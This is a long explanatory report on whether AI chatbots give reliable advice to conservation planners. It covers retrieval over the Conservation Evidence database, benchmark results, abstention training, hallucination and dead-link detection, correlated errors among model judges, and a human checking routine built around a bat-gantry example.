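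Finally, if a bat colony shrinks years after the road opens, someone would have to trace the loss back through the crossing design and the consultant's report to a chatbot's answer. The official files may not include that answer, especially if someone used ChatGPT on a home computer, as one respondent to the ocean survey does.

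## Does connecting the chatbot to a trusted database solve the problem?

The invented Scottish trial reached the planner because the chatbot could search the whole web. If it could search only the Conservation Evidence database, it would never find the consultant's report, and a researcher would have read and summarised every study it retrieved. In the main test of this idea, access to the database raised the best model's score on conservation exam questions from 70% to 90%. But there seems to be no published test of how good such a system's written advice is.

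### How the search finds the gantry page

Before the model writes anything, search software has to choose which pages to give it. For the planner's question, the software has to find the page that summarises the three gantry studies among thousands of others, including similar pages on underpasses, overpasses and green bridges.

The oldest method is keyword search. A standard formula, BM25, scores a page D against a question Q by adding up a score for each word q in the question:

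score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(q) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L/A))

- f is the number of times the word appears on the page.
- L is the length of the page, and A is the average length of all pages.
- k₁ and b are settings, often 1.2 and 0.75. The first limits how much repeated mentions add, and the second sets how much a long page is marked down for its length.
- IDF(q) is a weight for rarity, ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)), where N is the number of pages and n is the number that contain the word.

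Suppose 2 of 2,250 pages contain "gantries", 100 contain "bats", and the two pages below are of average length. The word counts are made up, but the scores follow from the formula.

| Word | Rarity weight | Gantry page | Underpass page |
|---|---|---|---|
| gantries | 6.8 | 4 mentions, scores 11.5 | 0 mentions, scores 0 |
| bats | 3.1 | 10 mentions, scores 6.1 | 10 mentions, scores 6.1 |
| Total | | 17.6 | 6.1 |

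The rare word decides the result. Ten more mentions of "bats" would add only about 0.3 to the underpass page's score.

Keyword search fails when the planner and the page use different words. A planner asking about gantries might type "Will cables over the bypass keep pipistrelles clear of lorries?" The Conservation Evidence page uses "wires", "road", "*Pipistrellus*" and "traffic" instead, so the page would score close to zero.

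Searching by meaning avoids this problem. A small language model turns each page into an embedding, a long list of numbers that we can picture as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The model is trained to put texts with related meanings close together. The software turns the question into a point in the same way and picks the nearest pages.

With only two dimensions, the question might be at (0.6, 0.8), the gantry page at (0.8, 0.6) and a page about peat bogs at (1, 0). One common measure of closeness multiplies the matching coordinates and adds the results. The gantry page scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and the peat page scores 0.6. The weakness of this method is that the underpass and overpass pages would also score highly, because they are also about bats crossing roads.

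Hybrid search combines the two methods. It takes the best five pages from each and passes them to another small model, called a reranker. The reranker processes the question together with each page and scores how well they match. This is more precise than comparing points, but too slow to do for every page in the database. The top two pages then go to the chatbot's model along with the question.

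### Ten models take an exam

Iyer, Christie and colleagues compared these methods in *Careful design of Large Language Model pipelines enables expert-level retrieval*, the 2025 Cambridge test. They used the 2,250 actions with at least one study. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote three or four multiple-choice questions about each action, with four options per question. Automatic filters then removed questions whose wording revealed the answer or that had more than one right option, leaving 1,867 questions.

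Ten models from 2024 took the exam under six conditions. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, which did best.

| What the model received | GPT-4o's score | How often it had the right page |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (answering from memory) | 69.8% | – |
| Two pages from keyword search | 83.2% | 61.8% |
| Two pages from search by meaning | 86.1% | 75.2% |
| Two pages from hybrid search | 90.2% | 83.2% |
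| The right page and a random one on the same topic | 94.4% | 100% |
| The right page only | 95.3% | 100% |

Without the database, all ten models scored between 62.6% and 69.8%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The database is free online, so the models had probably seen parts of it in training. GPT-4o's score rose by 25.5 points when it was given the right page and by 20.4 points, or 80% as much, when it used hybrid search. For the other nine models, hybrid search produced between 63% and 77% of the gain from being given the right page.

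Search by meaning found a page on the right broad topic, such as bats, for 85.8% of questions, but found the right page for only 75.2%. Keyword search found the right topic for 62.7% and the right page for 61.8%.

If GPT-4o scored 94.4% whenever it had the right page, it must have scored about 70% when hybrid search missed that page, the same as its score from memory. A planner would find such a miss hard to notice, because the answer would still link to two genuine database pages.

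The models did relatively well on bats and worse on reptiles, butterflies and moths, and invasive freshwater species. Iyer and colleagues saw no obvious pattern in which groups or regions the models handled badly.

### Did the models match the experts?

To compare the models with people, two researchers chose 45 clear questions that each had a single right answer. Six other members of the Conservation Evidence team answered all 45 with the database open. They averaged 94.8% and typically took about 2 minutes 20 seconds per question. With hybrid search, the models scored between 86.7% and 97.8%. The experts linked to the right page for 87.8% of questions, and hybrid search found it for 88.9%.

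Only the smallest Llama model did significantly worse than the experts, so Iyer and colleagues call the performance of most models comparable. But with 45 questions, each one is worth 2.2 percentage points, and a model that gets 42 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 82% to 98%. Another small model, Gemma 2 9B, got 2.7 fewer answers right on average than a randomly chosen expert, and even this difference wasn't significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests. To show that models and experts are equally good, the researchers would have to decide how large a gap matters and then ask enough questions to rule it out.

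The six people were a small but unusually strong group. They built the database, so they can probably find information in it faster than any planner could. But the exam tested how well they could look things up, and a planner consulting an expert would also want an opinion about the road.

### What the exam left out

Every exam question had an answer in the database, but 1,640 of the 3,890 actions listed at the time (42%) had no study behind them. If the planner asks about one of those, the model should reply that the database has no test of it. The exam didn't test whether models would do this, and models often guess when they should abstain.

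The filters also removed questions that depended only on the database's ratings, such as "How effective is…?" The planner's question about gantries is this kind of question.

Choosing from four options is easier than giving advice, which requires deciding which findings to mention, how confident to sound and what to warn about. Iyer and colleagues describe their scores as a plausible upper limit and expect worse results for free text and more complex questions.

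Each question also concerned a single action, whereas a planner often has to choose between several. Conservation Evidence's *Development of a cost-effective method for monitoring the effectiveness of mitigation* shows that one 2015 report supplies evidence for four pages, on gantries, underpasses, overpasses and green bridges. If a system passed on only two of these pages, the model would have to compare four structures with evidence on half of them. Passing on more pages would help, but adding a single random page to the right one lowered every model's score, by 0.9 points for GPT-4o and 4.3 points for the smallest Llama. Today's models probably handle long documents better.

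Claude 3.5 Sonnet came eighth of the ten models with hybrid search, so any advantage it had from writing the questions seems to have mattered little.

### Do general chatbots "misinform decision-makers"?

Iyer and colleagues conclude that general models used as supplied are likely to "perform poorly and misinform decision-makers". They base this on the chatbots' scores when answering from memory. An adviser who gets at least 30% of multiple-choice questions wrong is a poor one, so the warning was reasonable for chatbots that answered that way. But the experiment didn't involve any decision-makers or test a chatbot that could search the web.

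Most chatbots can now do that, and they run on much stronger models. A current one might well find the free gantry page and summarise it correctly, or it might find a manufacturer's brochure instead. Putting the 45 checked questions to today's chatbots with search switched on would take little effort and show how far the warning still holds. Nobody seems to have published such a test, so the warning remains a prediction for current products.

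### A trusted collection or the open web?

The most direct comparison comes from Iceland, where a university service answers the public's questions about the European Union. Before a referendum on reopening talks to join the EU, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, had Google's Gemini models answer 287 questions twice, once using about 670 articles that experts had written for the service between 2011 and 2013, and once using the open web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers.

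| Reviewers' judgement | Expert articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| At least one source flagged as unfit | 6% | 35% |
| Factually accurate, if it answered the question | 89% | 85% |
| Fit to publish after minor edits, if it answered the question | 87% | 72% |

The expert articles often had nothing on events since 2013. In those cases the model's answer was usually that it lacked the information, which is what a planner would want. When the articles covered a question, the answers were at least as good as those from the web. The difference in factual accuracy is small enough to be due to chance.

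The figures for flagged sources aren't directly comparable, because reviewers could flag expert articles only for being out of date and web pages only for being untrustworthy or irrelevant. Still, they flagged a source in over a third of the web answers they read, and those answers were about as fluent and relevant as the rest.

Einarsson and colleagues also tested whether instructions could fix this. When they gave the model a list of trusted websites to prefer, those sites' share of its citations rose only from 12% to 21%. A planner who types "use only reliable sources" shouldn't expect much improvement. The study covered politics in a language with few speakers, though, and reliable pages on bats may be easier or harder to find.

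A test of newer models in medicine produced a disputed result. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence, a tool built for doctors, with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all three with web search. The researchers showed 149 doctors pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, without naming the tools. On accuracy, the doctors preferred OpenEvidence's answer to GPT-5.5's in 45% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5's in 15%, and rated the rest about equal. OpenEvidence also beat the other two models, and its lead was widest on source quality.

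The researchers have no ties to OpenEvidence, but the company supplied the main set of questions, ran the survey and paid the doctors. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors it invited completed the survey. They typically spent about two minutes on each pair of answers, so they were mostly judging which one seemed more accurate. On questions from an outside test, the tool's overall lead on accuracy fell from 25 percentage points to 14.

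*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion. A later version tested newer models and appeared in *Nature Medicine*. The medical publisher JMIR reports that OpenEvidence alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest and serious flaws in the method and asked the journal to retract the paper. Feng and colleagues note that the rival study used only 12 doctors, all from one institution. For now, neither result settles whether a specialised tool beats a good general chatbot with web search.

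### Why retrieval helps more in some tests than others

Retrieval often helps less than it did in the Cambridge exam, where it brought a 20-point gain. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) tested downloadable models on biomedical questions, using four search methods and four document collections, and found only modest gains. It suggests that retrieval may help more with highly specialised facts than with common health questions, which models can often answer from memory. The review *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* found one study that had tried retrieval, which made the answers more usable but no more accurate.

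Conservation probably suits retrieval well, because so many of its facts are obscure. The Cambridge exam also made retrieval look better than it would in ordinary use, because Claude wrote each question from a page that the search could then find. Real users don't base their questions on those pages, and a planner may not know the word "gantry".

The best retrieval method also varies. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) got its best results on medical exam questions by rewording the question, searching by meaning and then reranking the results. A team that builds a chatbot on its own documents therefore has to test several methods on them.

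### Keeping the database up to date

A curated collection goes out of date, as the Icelandic one did. The bat pages were published in a 2021 volume, so a chatbot limited to those pages could miss a gantry study from last year. According to the blog post *Conserving with code*, building the Conservation Evidence database took an estimated 75 person-years, and the manual method can add only a few hundred papers a year.

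The Cambridge team's answer is a living evidence database of the kind it proposed in *Nature*. *AI-assisted Living Evidence Databases for Conservation Science* (2025) describes software that collects papers from publishers, screens them for relevance in several stages and extracts set details from each one. People help refine the relevance criteria, and a statistical rule determines when to stop screening. Conservation Evidence's *News update* (2026) reports that the system has screened about 250 million papers.

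In a test against an earlier manual review, the software ran without human help and found 97% of the studies the reviewers had included. It also found many relevant studies they had missed, so the manual review was an imperfect standard.

Missing 3% of studies matters more for actions with few studies. If every study had the same independent 97% chance of being found, the software would miss at least one study for about 9% of the actions that have three. The 97% figure also doesn't measure how many irrelevant papers the software let through, or whether it recorded the right details from the relevant ones.

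Recording details from papers can be much harder than finding the papers. Hodgson, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effectiveness of ontology-grounded AI term extraction using OntoGPT*, had GPT-4o extract 11 details from each of 80 papers on restoring coastal wetlands. Its answers scored an average of 65% for agreement with human reviewers, with half marks for a partial match. The model did well on map coordinates (94%) but badly on monitoring methods (51%) and the date restoration ended (50%). A newer model might do better, but errors in recording methods would be serious because the strength of a study depends on its design.

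To guard against this, the Cambridge project has experts verify every stage when the stakes are higher, according to Evidence TAP's *What we're building*. For urgent questions, the system can answer with minimal human checking. Each entry also links to its source.

Access to papers is another limit. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) tested how well five AI tools could find the 102 articles covered by a published review of a weather pattern. Their success depended mainly on what they could access. The tools copied quotations accurately but couldn't write a good review on their own. The Cambridge team has had to negotiate with publishers for full texts, and ai@cam (2025), the university's AI programme, reports that licences will keep some of the living database from being openly available.

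### Can a planner use such a system today?

Members of the same team are building a chatbot called the Conservation Evidence Copilot, which searches the database and cites the studies behind its answers. Evidence TAP's *News* describes it as an early version for invited testers, so most planners can't use it yet. According to ai@cam's *Conservation Co-pilot*, the main challenge is making sure the AI represents the evidence faithfully. There seem to be no published results on how well it does this.

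Earth Genome, which builds environmental data tools, developed an assistant called Eco to guide people through the early design of biodiversity projects, including the choice of standards and monitoring methods. Eco could save users a lot of reading, but guiding project design is a different task from judging whether an action works.

Until the Copilot opens to the public, a planner can retrieve the gantry page by hand, paste it into an ordinary chatbot and ask the question. This resembles the condition in which GPT-4o scored 95.3%, although the planner has to find the right page first. The model could still misread the page or cite it for a claim it doesn't support.

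### Gaps in the evidence and local fit

Retrieval can supply only the studies that exist. The database rates green bridges, which carry vegetation across a road, as "Unknown effectiveness" because it has just one study of them. That study covered a single bridge in the UK, which 121 of the study's 125 bats (97%) used, according to Conservation Evidence's *Install green bridges as road/railway crossing structures for bats*. A chatbot that quoted the 97% without the rating would make green bridges look like a proven solution.

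Many studies also don't measure what a planner needs to know. *How well do wildlife crossing structures help animals across roads?* reports that only 14% of studies of crossing structures tested whether the structures improved or maintained animals' movement. Most had no benchmark, such as counts from before construction or from a similar road without a crossing. Even if a search engine finds all of these studies, the planner may still lack that comparison.

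Search also cannot correct for the evidence's bias towards places where researchers have worked. It ranks pages by how well they match the question, so planners in Kenya and Northumberland who ask the same question about gantries will get the same page.

Decision-makers care a great deal about this kind of fit. In *Understanding Conservation Decision-makers' Preferences for Evidence*, Jeevachandran and Christie asked 62 of them to choose repeatedly between two pieces of evidence that differed in six ways, including their source, age, habitat and species. How closely the species matched the respondent's species of interest had the most influence (32% of the total), followed by the type of evidence (18%). In interviews, people often cared more about whether a study covered the right species in the right habitat than about how recent or long-running it was. They were willing to use less relevant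 evidence if its context was clear.

A retrieval system could make the context of every result clear by including the species, habitat and country. Even then, finding out whether Kenyan bats will use a gantry would require a roadside survey with a bat detector.

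## Can software catch errors before anyone relies on them?

When the Cambridge system's search missed the right page, GPT-4o answered anyway and got about 30% of those questions wrong. Better software might have made it abstain, or caught the wrong answer before a planner saw it. Such safeguards work best on errors that vary between attempts or that a program can detect by looking up the facts, but they often miss errors that a model repeats every time.

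### Training a model to abstain

Ordinary scoring rewards guessing, so one remedy is to train a model under different scoring. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models this way on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and "I don't know" earned a reward, r, that the researchers varied. A model with probability p of being right scores 2p − 1 on average by answering, so abstaining scores higher when p is below (1 + r)/2. The table gives the results for the larger model, Qwen-3-4B.

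| Reward for "I don't know" | Abstaining pays below | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 67.5% | 32.5% | – |
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a reward of −0.5 for abstaining gave no advantage over guessing, and the model never abstained. At a reward of 0.3, wrong answers fell by two-thirds. But every question had a right answer, and the model lost nearly one right answer for each wrong one it avoided. At the same reward, the smaller model replied "I don't know" to every question. The test had only about 100 questions, so these results are rough.

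The reward alone failed on open-ended maths problems. The smaller model almost never wrote "I don't know" to begin with, so the training had almost nothing to reinforce. When Jha and colleagues first trained it on examples of abstaining, wrong answers fell from 50% to 26%, but right answers also fell, from 50% to 35%.

Penalizing errors too heavily in training can make a model useless. In an experiment in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small model was right about 70% of the time when it answered school maths problems. After training with a penalty of about 9 points per error, it abstained on at least 99% of problems, including every one it had previously solved in all eight attempts. It had learned to abstain whether or not it could solve the problem.

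*DeclineCraft* (2026) found a milder version of this in models that had documents to draw on. Tuning one small model to abstain raised the share of unanswerable questions it declined from 36% to 89%, but the tuned model attempted only 44% of the answerable ones. It was hardly more accurate on those than the untuned version. Other systems correctly answered about two-thirds of the answerable questions it declined. A planner using such a model might often get "I don't know" in reply to questions about actions that the database covers well.

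These were all small models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon rarely guesses, but without its accuracy score we can't tell how many correct answers it withholds.

### Instructions and a gate

People who can't retrain a model can tell it to abstain when the evidence is insufficient, or put a program between the model and the user. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested both. The program, or "gate", calculates a support deficit:

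S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

A is the share of three attempts that agree, P is how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded, and C is the share of the answer's words that appear in the supplied documents. The gate blocks any answer with S above 0.55.

Hintsanen used 50 test items, ten of each of five kinds. Only one kind had a clear answer in the documents. The others included missing answers and sources that contradicted each other, and there the model was supposed to abstain. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

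| Safeguard | Answered when it should have abstained (all 50 items) | Answered despite conflicting sources | Refused an answerable question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 100% | 0% |
| Instruction | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Gate | 20% | 70% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The gate did badly when sources conflicted because the model picked one source and used it every time. Suppose the planner's chatbot has both the 2001 guidance, which assumed bats would use new crossings, and the 2012 counts, which undercut that assumption. If the chatbot follows the guidance on every attempt, its answers agree with each other and their wording appears in a real document, so the gate lets them through.

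With ten items of each kind, a 10% refusal rate means one question. For both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, the instruction alone also did as well as the instruction and gate together. The gate mattered more for the older GPT-3.5-turbo, which followed the instruction to abstain on only 62 of 100 questions given without documents. The gate blocked its answers to the other 38. However, Hintsanen counted every answer in that test as an error, even a true one. C is zero without documents, so the gate blocks most answers from memory, right or wrong.

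### Asking several times and comparing meanings

Invented details often change from one attempt to the next, like the three wrong birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a test. Their software asks a model the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other. It then measures how spread out the groups are:

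SE = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of answers in a group, and the sum is over all groups. Suppose the planner's chatbot answers three questions five times each. The answers below are hypothetical.

| Question | Five answers, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Where did researchers test a gantry in 2016? | France (3), Germany (1), Ireland (1) | 1.37 |
| How many bats crossed at it? | 97, 45, 120, 210, 64 | 2.32 |
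| Do gantries help bats cross safely? | "Yes", in five different wordings | 0 |

For the first question, the "France" group contributes 0.6 × 0.74 = 0.44, and each of the others contributes 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.46. The high score for the second question is a sign that the planner should look up the count. The third answer is the most harmful, but it scores zero, so the planner gets no warning.

Farquhar and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. The average across 30 combinations of models and tasks was 79%, compared with 50% by chance. They said that the method catches only arbitrary errors, not those a model makes consistently because of its training.

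Newer results are weaker. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detection methods, and on question answering semantic entropy scored only 59% to 66% with four more recent small models. A method that needs less computation, based on how probable the model found the words of a single answer, scored 67% to 76%. The best methods use the model's internal activity, which users of commercial chatbots can't access. *OpenHalDet* used five answers per question and Farquhar and colleagues used ten, so the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable.

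Part of the weakness comes from errors that a model repeats. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, asked a small Llama model each question ten times. For about 12% of its hallucinations, all ten answers were identical. They then trained three models to vary their wording. The best version of the training improved error detection by 2.5 to 10.7 percentage points on the same measure, depending on the model and the questions.

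Checking whether a chatbot gives the same answer repeatedly can be nearly useless for catching errors on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to graduate-level science questions and competition maths. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong, only slightly below its 52% error rate over all the science questions. Some of the questions may have had faulty answer keys, and the model's preference for certain option letters explains some of the agreement.

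Inherited bias is especially hard to detect this way. If a chatbot recommends planting trees in 70% of conversations and managing fire and grazing in 30%, the semantic entropy of its advice is 0.88. If tuning shifts the split to 95.5% and 4.5%, entropy falls to 0.26, and if the model always recommends trees, it falls to zero. This narrowing makes the advice worse for savannas and also removes the variation that would show another answer exists.

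### Checking links

References are easier to check because a program can look them up. Rao and colleagues counted both invented web addresses and links to real pages that had since gone offline. Together, these dead links made up 5% to 18% of the addresses that the ten systems cited. Every dead link from four OpenAI chatbots appeared to be invented, whereas 65% of those from OpenAI's research agent led to pages that had once existed.

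A larger test covered 168,021 web addresses that three newer models cited in answers to experts' questions from 32 fields. About 8% were dead, with rates ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine.

Rao and colleagues then built a tool called urlhealth, which a model can use to check its links before it finishes an answer. The tool requests each page. If the page is missing, it searches the Wayback Machine for an old copy and, if it finds none, labels the address as probably invented. The model can then replace the bad links and check again. The last two columns come from a test on 435 of the experts' questions.

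| Model | Addresses per question, larger test | Dead links without the tool | Dead links with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 46.4 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.3 | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.7 | 6.1% | 0.1% |

These are large improvements, but the final rates probably understate how many links were dead. The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, usually because a site blocked automated visits or required payment. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 unclassified addresses in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that share holds for all the unclassified addresses, another 1% to 2% of each model's links were dead. The model also has to act on the tool's results. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, kept suggesting addresses that the tool had already rejected, and 7.5% of its final links were not live.

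A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. In Jeong's test of biomedical citations, this problem was far more common than a missing source, so even a perfect link checker would have missed most of the bad citations.

### Checking what the sources support

*Scientist Crew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a system with software auditors for this second kind of error. The system uses 30 language-model agents to write a research paper from experimental results. One agent checks each sentence that cites a paper against that paper's abstract. Another checks each claim against a list of what the results support.

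To test the auditors, Nguyen and Bagci took a finished paper, pointed five citations at the wrong sources and rewrote six claims to go beyond the evidence, for example by extending a result from one dataset to two. The auditors flagged all 11 errors in each of three runs. Across those runs, they raised no false alarms on the six untouched citations and a total of two on the 19 untouched claims.

Eleven errors in one four-page paper are far too few to establish a reliable detection rate. An auditor that catches only 55% of wrong citations would catch all five in the paper about one time in 20. Repeating the test on the same errors does little to rule out such luck. The system's developers also chose the errors themselves.

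Errors that nobody had planted were harder to catch. Two people checked five papers, two from this 30-agent system and three written by a single agent. Only one of 618 numbers was wrong, but five sentences claimed more than the study had tested. One was about "linear classifiers" in general, although the study had tested only one type. On the two tasks both systems attempted, each averaged 1.5 errors per paper, although the 30-agent system generated about 90 times as much text while producing its papers.

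The auditor had passed the overbroad sentences in the system's own papers because it matched each one to a narrower claim that the data supported. Nguyen and Bagci therefore had the system list what each study had not tested. For the 2012 gantry study, such a list would include other countries and other gantry designs, so an auditor could object to "few bats use gantries". The revised auditor caught four of the five sentences, up from three, but the developers had already seen those errors when they wrote the new rules.

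### Using one model to judge another

These auditors are language models that judge the work of other language models. Developers often use them because expert reviewers are slow and expensive. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of the practice. In the 13 studies it compared on simple agreement, model judges agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%.

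Some agreement happens by chance, so researchers also use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If two judges would agree half the time by chance, then 80% agreement gives a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The median kappa across ten studies was 0.78, which is fairly good.

The result also depends on which experts we compare the judge with. One model judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. In another study, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 on ordinary medical concepts and 0.24 on concepts that researchers had altered. The altered concepts are closer to what a planner needs a judge to catch.

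Model judges can be strict when a question has an official answer. In a test on legal questions reported in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers. It passed only about 3% of the wrong answers but rejected 15% of the right ones, often because they weren't specific enough. The planner's question about gantries has no official answer for a judge to check against.

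Models also tend to make the same mistakes because they learn from much of the same text. A second model may have learned the same outdated guidance on bats and so fail to flag an answer based on it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, 87% of them on average picked the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

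Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap more directly. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had already labelled. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always fail on the same items. The number of independent votes that the panel is worth is then:

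9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

Kohli estimated that a panel of nine independent judges of the same quality would have scored about 94%, but the real panel scored 72%. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. People disagreed about many of these items too, so panels might score higher on plain facts. But better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models overlap more.

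### What gets past two checks

This example uses made-up numbers to show the effect of shared blind spots. Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. We run two checks on every claim and set aside any that either check flags. Each check misses 20% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones.

If the checks fail independently, both miss a false claim 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If their failures are correlated, the chance is:

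m² + φ × m × (1 − m)

where m is the miss rate of each check and φ is the correlation. With Kohli's average of 0.39, this gives 0.04 + 0.39 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 10.2%. We assume the same correlation for false alarms. Kohli measured it on a different task and for errors of all kinds, so the true value for a pair of fact-checkers could be higher or lower.

| Checks | False claims that pass | True claims wrongly flagged | False share of claims that pass |
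|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| One | 20 | 90 | 2.4% |
| Two, independent | 4 | 171 | 0.5% |
| Two, correlated | 10 | 139 | 1.3% |

Two correlated checks are still better than one, but they let through two and a half times as many false claims as independent checks would. Somebody also has to review the claims that the software flagged, or the true ones among them will be lost.

This correlation could arise if neither check can detect about nine of the 100 false claims and each independently misses 12% of the rest. Adding a third check with the same blind spot would then reduce the number that pass only from ten to nine. If the third check failed independently of the other two, about two would pass. Judging a large panel of checks by the correlation between pairs can therefore make it look safer than it is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that on open-ended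 questions in maths, code and science, all the models failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as estimated from such correlations.

Advice to plant trees on a savanna could easily be one of the nine. A chatbot may give it on every attempt and cite real forest studies with working links, and a second model trained on similar text may well give the same advice.

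## What checks and rules should people and organisations use?

People can catch errors that language models share if they know something the models don't, or if they check the facts elsewhere. For example, several models may all recommend planting trees on a savanna, but a herder who has grazed cattle there for years would probably object. But people get tired and tend to trust confident answers, so it helps to have a fixed routine and clear rules about who is responsible.

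### A checking routine for the gantry question

A planner who asks a chatbot about bat gantries could follow eight steps. Researchers have tested parts of some of these steps. The steps marked "opinion only" rest on expert judgement.

| Step | Error it can catch | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the evidence before the recommendation | Advice with no studies behind it, misread studies | Some, from a literature review |
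| Ask for contrary findings | One-sided or flattering answers | Opinion only |
| Open each source | Invented references, unsupported claims | Good for invented references, weaker for unsupported claims |
| Check each source's status | Retracted studies, outdated guidance | Opinion only |
| Check local fit | Inherited bias | Opinion only |
| Consult the database | Missing studies, wrong verdicts | Good for looking up facts |
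| Ask a local expert | Advice that doesn't suit the site | Opinion only |
| Record what you did | None directly, but others can trace errors later | Opinion only |

The planner first asks the chatbot which studies have tested gantries, and for the place, species, number of bats and a quoted passage from each. The planner can ask for a recommendation later, after reading the findings without knowing which option the chatbot favours.

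Krishna Moorthy, Qi and colleagues found a similar request useful in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Ecological Literature Reviews*. They had GPT-4o mini, now an old model, extract details from abstracts about drones and robots that monitor ecosystems. In one study, researchers used drones to map eelgrass meadows and examined how the meadows affected fish, but the model often gave fish as the organism the drones had monitored. Asking the model to justify its answers helped the team see how such errors arose and reword the instructions. But Steyvers and colleagues found that readers tend to trust longer explanations more, so justifications can also mislead.

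Next, the planner starts a new conversation and asks for studies that found gantries ineffective, then for studies that found them effective. Together, these requests should turn up the British counts and the paper *Bat Overpasses Help Bats to Cross Roads Safely*. The chatbot might also invent a study to fit either request, so the planner has to check these results like any others.

Opening each source exposes most invented references. In the US health case, a lawyer found them by looking up every citation. This check works less well when a real source supports only part of a claim. Doctors using CORA often gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. The planner should therefore find the exact passage and compare it with the chatbot's sentence.

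The journal's own page should show whether it has retracted a paper, and a guidance document's date shows whether it predates the 2012 counts. To check whether each study applies locally, the planner lists its species, habitat and country beside those of the bypass. None of the gantry studies would match a road in Kenya.

The planner then reads the Conservation Evidence pages on gantries and underpasses. If the chatbot's answer differs from the ratings on those pages, the planner can compare the studies behind each. The experts in the Cambridge test looked up facts in the database very accurately, although they know it far better than most planners do.

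A local bat ecologist may know where the bats cross and which species they are, which the planner couldn't learn from any database. But an expert's word isn't enough on its own, since experts in Britain were willing to vouch for bat gantries even though bat counts didn't show that the gantries worked.

Finally, the planner saves the question, the answer, the chatbot's name and version, the date and a list of the sources they opened. In *Leveraging AI to improve evidence synthesis in conservation*, Berger-Tal, Wong and colleagues recommend reporting the prompts and warn that the same model may answer differently later. The planner therefore needs to keep the answer too. An auditor who later finds a false reference could then work out whether it affected the decision.

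### How many sources to check

A team reviewing a thousand papers may not be able to open every one. Krishna Moorthy and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of the model's outputs by hand, such as 10%, and rewording the instructions until accuracy stops improving. With their final instructions, the model correctly identified the country in 97% of 225 abstracts, the habitat type in 80% and the monitored organism in 81%.

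Random checks are useful for estimating how often a model is wrong, but they can easily miss a particular mistake. Suppose six of a report's 40 references don't support their claims. If the planner checks four at random, the chance of including any of the six is only about 49%. Checking ten raises it to 85%. The planner should therefore check every reference that the decision depends on and a random sample of the rest.

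### Rules for evidence syntheses

Four organisations that publish evidence syntheses have a joint position on AI. Cochrane and JBI work mainly in health, the Campbell Collaboration in social policy, and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence in environmental management. As Flemyng et al. (2025) explain, researchers may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour of their review.

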